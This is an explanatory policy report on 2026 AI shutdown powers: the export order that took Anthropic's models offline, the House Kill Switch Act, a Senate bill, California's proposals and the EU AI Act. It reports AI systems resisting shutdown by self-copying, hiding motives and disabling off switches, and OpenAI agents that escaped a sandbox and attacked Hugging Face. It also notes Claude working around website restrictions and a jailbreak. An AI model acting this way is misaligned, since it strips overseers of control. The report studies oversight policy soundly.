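In June 2026, the US government forced two leading Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline without any kill-switch law. Anthropic had launched them only days before it received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive that cited national security authorities. The directive required the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

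Export controls normally restrict who may receive sensitive goods or technology, and this order formally restricted who could use the models. It became a shutdown because Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", the company said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that this happened late on Friday, so the company took less than seven hours to read the letter, decide what it required and comply. OpenAI had needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, but cutting off access is simpler than replacing a model with an earlier version.

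The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It later said that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, but the letter gave outsiders no technical case to compare with the company's account.

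Restarting the models took far longer than stopping them. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the company's 30 June notice that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. By then, most customers had been without the models for about 19 days.

Anthropic apologised to its customers, who could switch to its older models if their software worked with them. A business that could not switch would have been in trouble. If the retailer from the earlier example had run its refund agent on Fable 5, its simple rule would have settled three quarters of the requests and left 14,400 a day for employees. At three minutes each, those would have taken 720 hours of work, or 90 eight-hour shifts, every day for 19 days. The retailer could have handled one such day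 with its plan, but for an outage this long it would have needed a second model that it had already tested.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have kept the models running for Americans. But companies would have to collect proof of citizenship from users, which many people would dislike.

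### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), numbered H.R. 9917, has a sponsor from each party. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, brought it to the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the federal government a shutdown power designed for AI. Two definitions in the bill determine which companies it covers.

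A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at the prevailing price of cloud computing. A "covered entity" operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface. It and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Because the first threshold depends on cloud prices, a model that needed $120 million of computing might drop below it if those prices fell by a quarter. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, which could correct for falling prices.

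Covered entities would have to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the technology down.

The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Under the bill, however, the department only has to consider requiring throttling, or slowing a system. Throttling is on a graduated list of such measures, along with disabling single capabilities and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The list closely resembles the "deployment corrections" that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023, and the bill uses the same term.

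The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- The technology sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
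- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or during other structured testing.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied, all as soon as practicable. The department verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This check is sound because a company may sincerely report a complete shutdown and later find another version running, as OpenAI did in July. The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, no expiry date for an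 order and no conditions for a restart.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be considered refused. A mistaken order could therefore stand for a week before the request was decided. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days.

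Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. They could be fined up to $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so it could hardly afford to resist. A company that earns $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, might accept the fine to stay online. The department could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order against such a company.

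### How the Act would have applied in 2026

The Act would not have authorised the June order, because a user who talks a model into finding software flaws is misusing it, and misuse is not among the four kinds of incident. The Act would not have prevented the order either, because it does not change export controls.

The bill fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly. OpenAI could have argued that the exemption for structured testing applied because the attack arose from an evaluation. The department could have replied that the test stopped being controlled once the agents left their sandbox. The bill also covers only technology that a company sells, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never offered to customers and that presumably earned nothing. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale.

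The bill's draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, which helps to explain the poor fit. DW, the German broadcaster, pointed out a similar gap in the companies' voluntary commitments, which concern checks before a product's release and would not stop a model still in testing. Any later version of the bill should explicitly cover internal systems, since a model can break into another company's servers without having been released to customers.

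In other respects, the definition is very broad. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites, including during ordinary internal use. Read literally, "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" might cover some of these cases, although a model evading a fee would not warrant a national shutdown. The proportionality rule should lead to a milder measure, but the Secretary decides which one.

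### The Senate bill and the state of play in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch. The seller would decide when to use it and no official could order a shutdown, so the bill is closer to SB 1047 than to the House bill. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy warned that a model able to improve itself might eventually escape effective human control.

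On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, so the Senate did not vote on the bill's merits. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, counted the blocked bill as Congress's latest failure to advance AI legislation.

Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay. Paul's worry is reasonable for an open-ended mandate. It applies less to the House bill, whose thresholds would exempt nearly all medical software. However, a doctor's software would still stop working if it depended on a model the government had shut down.

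*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists two proposals with different aims, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. It reports that senators expected neither these nor Kennedy's bill to advance. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) describes the chance to act before the November elections as essentially gone.

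In CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu called for his bill to pass within the year. The legislative tracker used for PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### California's executive order and expert recommendations

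California Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 directed state agencies to speed up the implementation of two laws he had recently signed, and called for experts to recommend further changes. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither the order nor the two laws gives officials the power to shut down an AI model.

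*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists two ideas then under consideration: an emergency shutoff for frontier models and independent inspectors stationed inside AI companies. The governor appointed four advisers with backgrounds in government, universities and technology companies.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations, released on 18 November, that companies be required to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

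*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours.

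The demonstration improves on the federal bill, which requires a shutdown capability but provides for verifying it only after an emergency order. California's shorter reporting deadline also suits an emergency power better, because officials cannot order a shutdown in response to an incident that nobody has reported.

These proposals still need legislation. California's lawmakers return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A bill would have to define an emergency, name the official who decides, and give the company a way to appeal.

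California would also have to decide where a shutdown order applies. A company can usually check a user's location more easily than their nationality, so it could block a model in California alone, much as OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. That would protect Californians from a harmful chatbot but would not contain an agent that attacks computers over the internet. The state would have to order that agent shut down for everyone, and companies would probably challenge its right to do so in court.

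### The European Commission's power over market access

The European Union already has a binding power of this kind, although it is closer to a product recall than an emergency shutdown. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

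The Commission usually takes several steps before restricting a model. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Before requesting any measure, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding.

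A provider that ignores the Commission can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. If a euro were worth a dollar, that would equal the penalty for 60 days of defiance under the American bill. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

This procedure gives companies more chances to answer than Anthropic had in June, and it requires more evidence. But it is too slow for an accident that develops over a weekend. A market restriction applies only within the EU, so the model can keep running elsewhere. Like the American bill, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover accidents such as the one in July.

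| Measure | Who may order the stop | Grounds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No official directly; the developer decides | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | National security | In force; used against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Four kinds of incident | Bill in the House |
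| AI Emergency Button Act | No official; the company decides | Left to the company | Bill in the Senate; one senator blocked its fast passage |
| California's recommendations | The state | Emergency in which a company refuses to act | Proposal |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Breach of duties or systemic risk | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |

### When an official order would help

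Supporters of the House bill argue that the public should not have to rely on companies choosing to stop. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that also backs the bill, compares the shutdown power to a driver's foot "ready at the brake".

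Steinhauser identifies a real gap, but requiring companies to have a shutdown switch would fill much of it. The case for letting an official use the switch depends on there being companies that could stop a system but would not. In the laboratory accidents of 2026, companies stopped their systems once they understood what was happening, and most of the delay came before that point. An official would usually learn of an accident later than the company and would then have to consult other departments. The House bill gives the company 15 days to report, and the agents at Hugging Face would have been gone for well over a week by then.

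The Cruise case is a better argument for letting officials order a shutdown. The company withheld from its first written reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and it stopped its driverless cars nationwide only after California suspended its permits. A company may also hesitate because it would lose customers to a rival during the outage, or because its managers sincerely disagree about the danger. In such cases an order can stop the system days sooner, and it gives the decision to someone who answers to voters. California's condition that the company must have refused to act first fits this purpose well, as long as the law treats a long silence as a refusal.

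### Vague triggers and political misuse

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who gives the order, what it shuts off, and when it is justified. This is only partly fair to the House bill, which names the Secretary, lists the available measures, and sets a clear enough threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The objection is much stronger against the loss-of-control clause, which depends on what a developer "intended", and against proposals that have no legal text yet.

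Even a clearly worded law can be abused. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says the bill's catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power to order a shutdown. The same concern would apply to any later government. An official could order a shutdown to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to favour a competitor, and call it a safety measure. The company would remain offline while it appealed.

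Supporters can answer that the executive branch already has a less restrained power, which it used against Anthropic in June. The June letter gave no specific reason, whereas an order under the bill would require a finding that a listed incident had occurred and a report to Congress, and could be challenged in an appeals court. Anthropic rejects the June decision but supports a power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. But as long as export controls remain available for the same purpose, an official who cannot show that a listed incident occurred can avoid the bill's requirements by sending another letter like the one in June.

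The bill would also limit public accountability, because freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit. Some of that secrecy is sensible, since the information could help attackers. Congress could still require the department to publish the grounds for each order within a few days.

The proposal could also make shutdown orders temporary. If an order lapsed after 72 hours unless a court extended it, the government could act as quickly as under the current text, but a mistaken or malicious order would expire on its own. The court would need judges who could understand the evidence at short notice, and a real emergency might outlast the limit, but neither problem seems worse than an order with no end date.

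### Dependent services, attackers and copied weights

An order aimed at one company also affects everyone who uses its model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill could disrupt business continuity. The department would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but the clause on emergency orders does not repeat that duty. A hospital that uses the model might receive only the notice that companies must give "to the extent practicable". The department could ask companies in advance for a list of customers whose services protect life, and let those customers keep a restricted version or an older model if the danger allows.

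How much a compulsory switch would attract attackers depends on who controls it. The House bill leaves control with the company, which can already cut off its own users, so the law would create few new targets. A direct connection from a government office to every provider's systems would create many more. Even under the House bill, someone could forge an order. A provider should therefore agree with the department beforehand on how to confirm that an order is genuine, and practise doing so at night and on weekends.

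A lawful shutdown order may also fail. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to resist shutdown by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the off switch. A shutdown mechanism is still useful because most accidents involve no resistance.

Open-weight models would be harder to shut down, because an order to the developer would not affect copies that other people hold. A person who runs a copy at home would not meet the bill's revenue threshold, and a foreign operator could ignore the Secretary. In August, when Lieu urged Congress to act, he referred to unauthorised hacks by advanced "closed-weight models", which a developer can still withdraw. The bill would have the department consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions, but that would not give anyone control over existing copies.

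Ordered shutdowns could even increase the use of such copies. After losing a model for 19 days, a business has a good reason to run an open-weight one on its own servers, where officials cannot shut it down by sending a letter to a supplier. That would make the business more resilient but leave officials with fewer systems they could stop.
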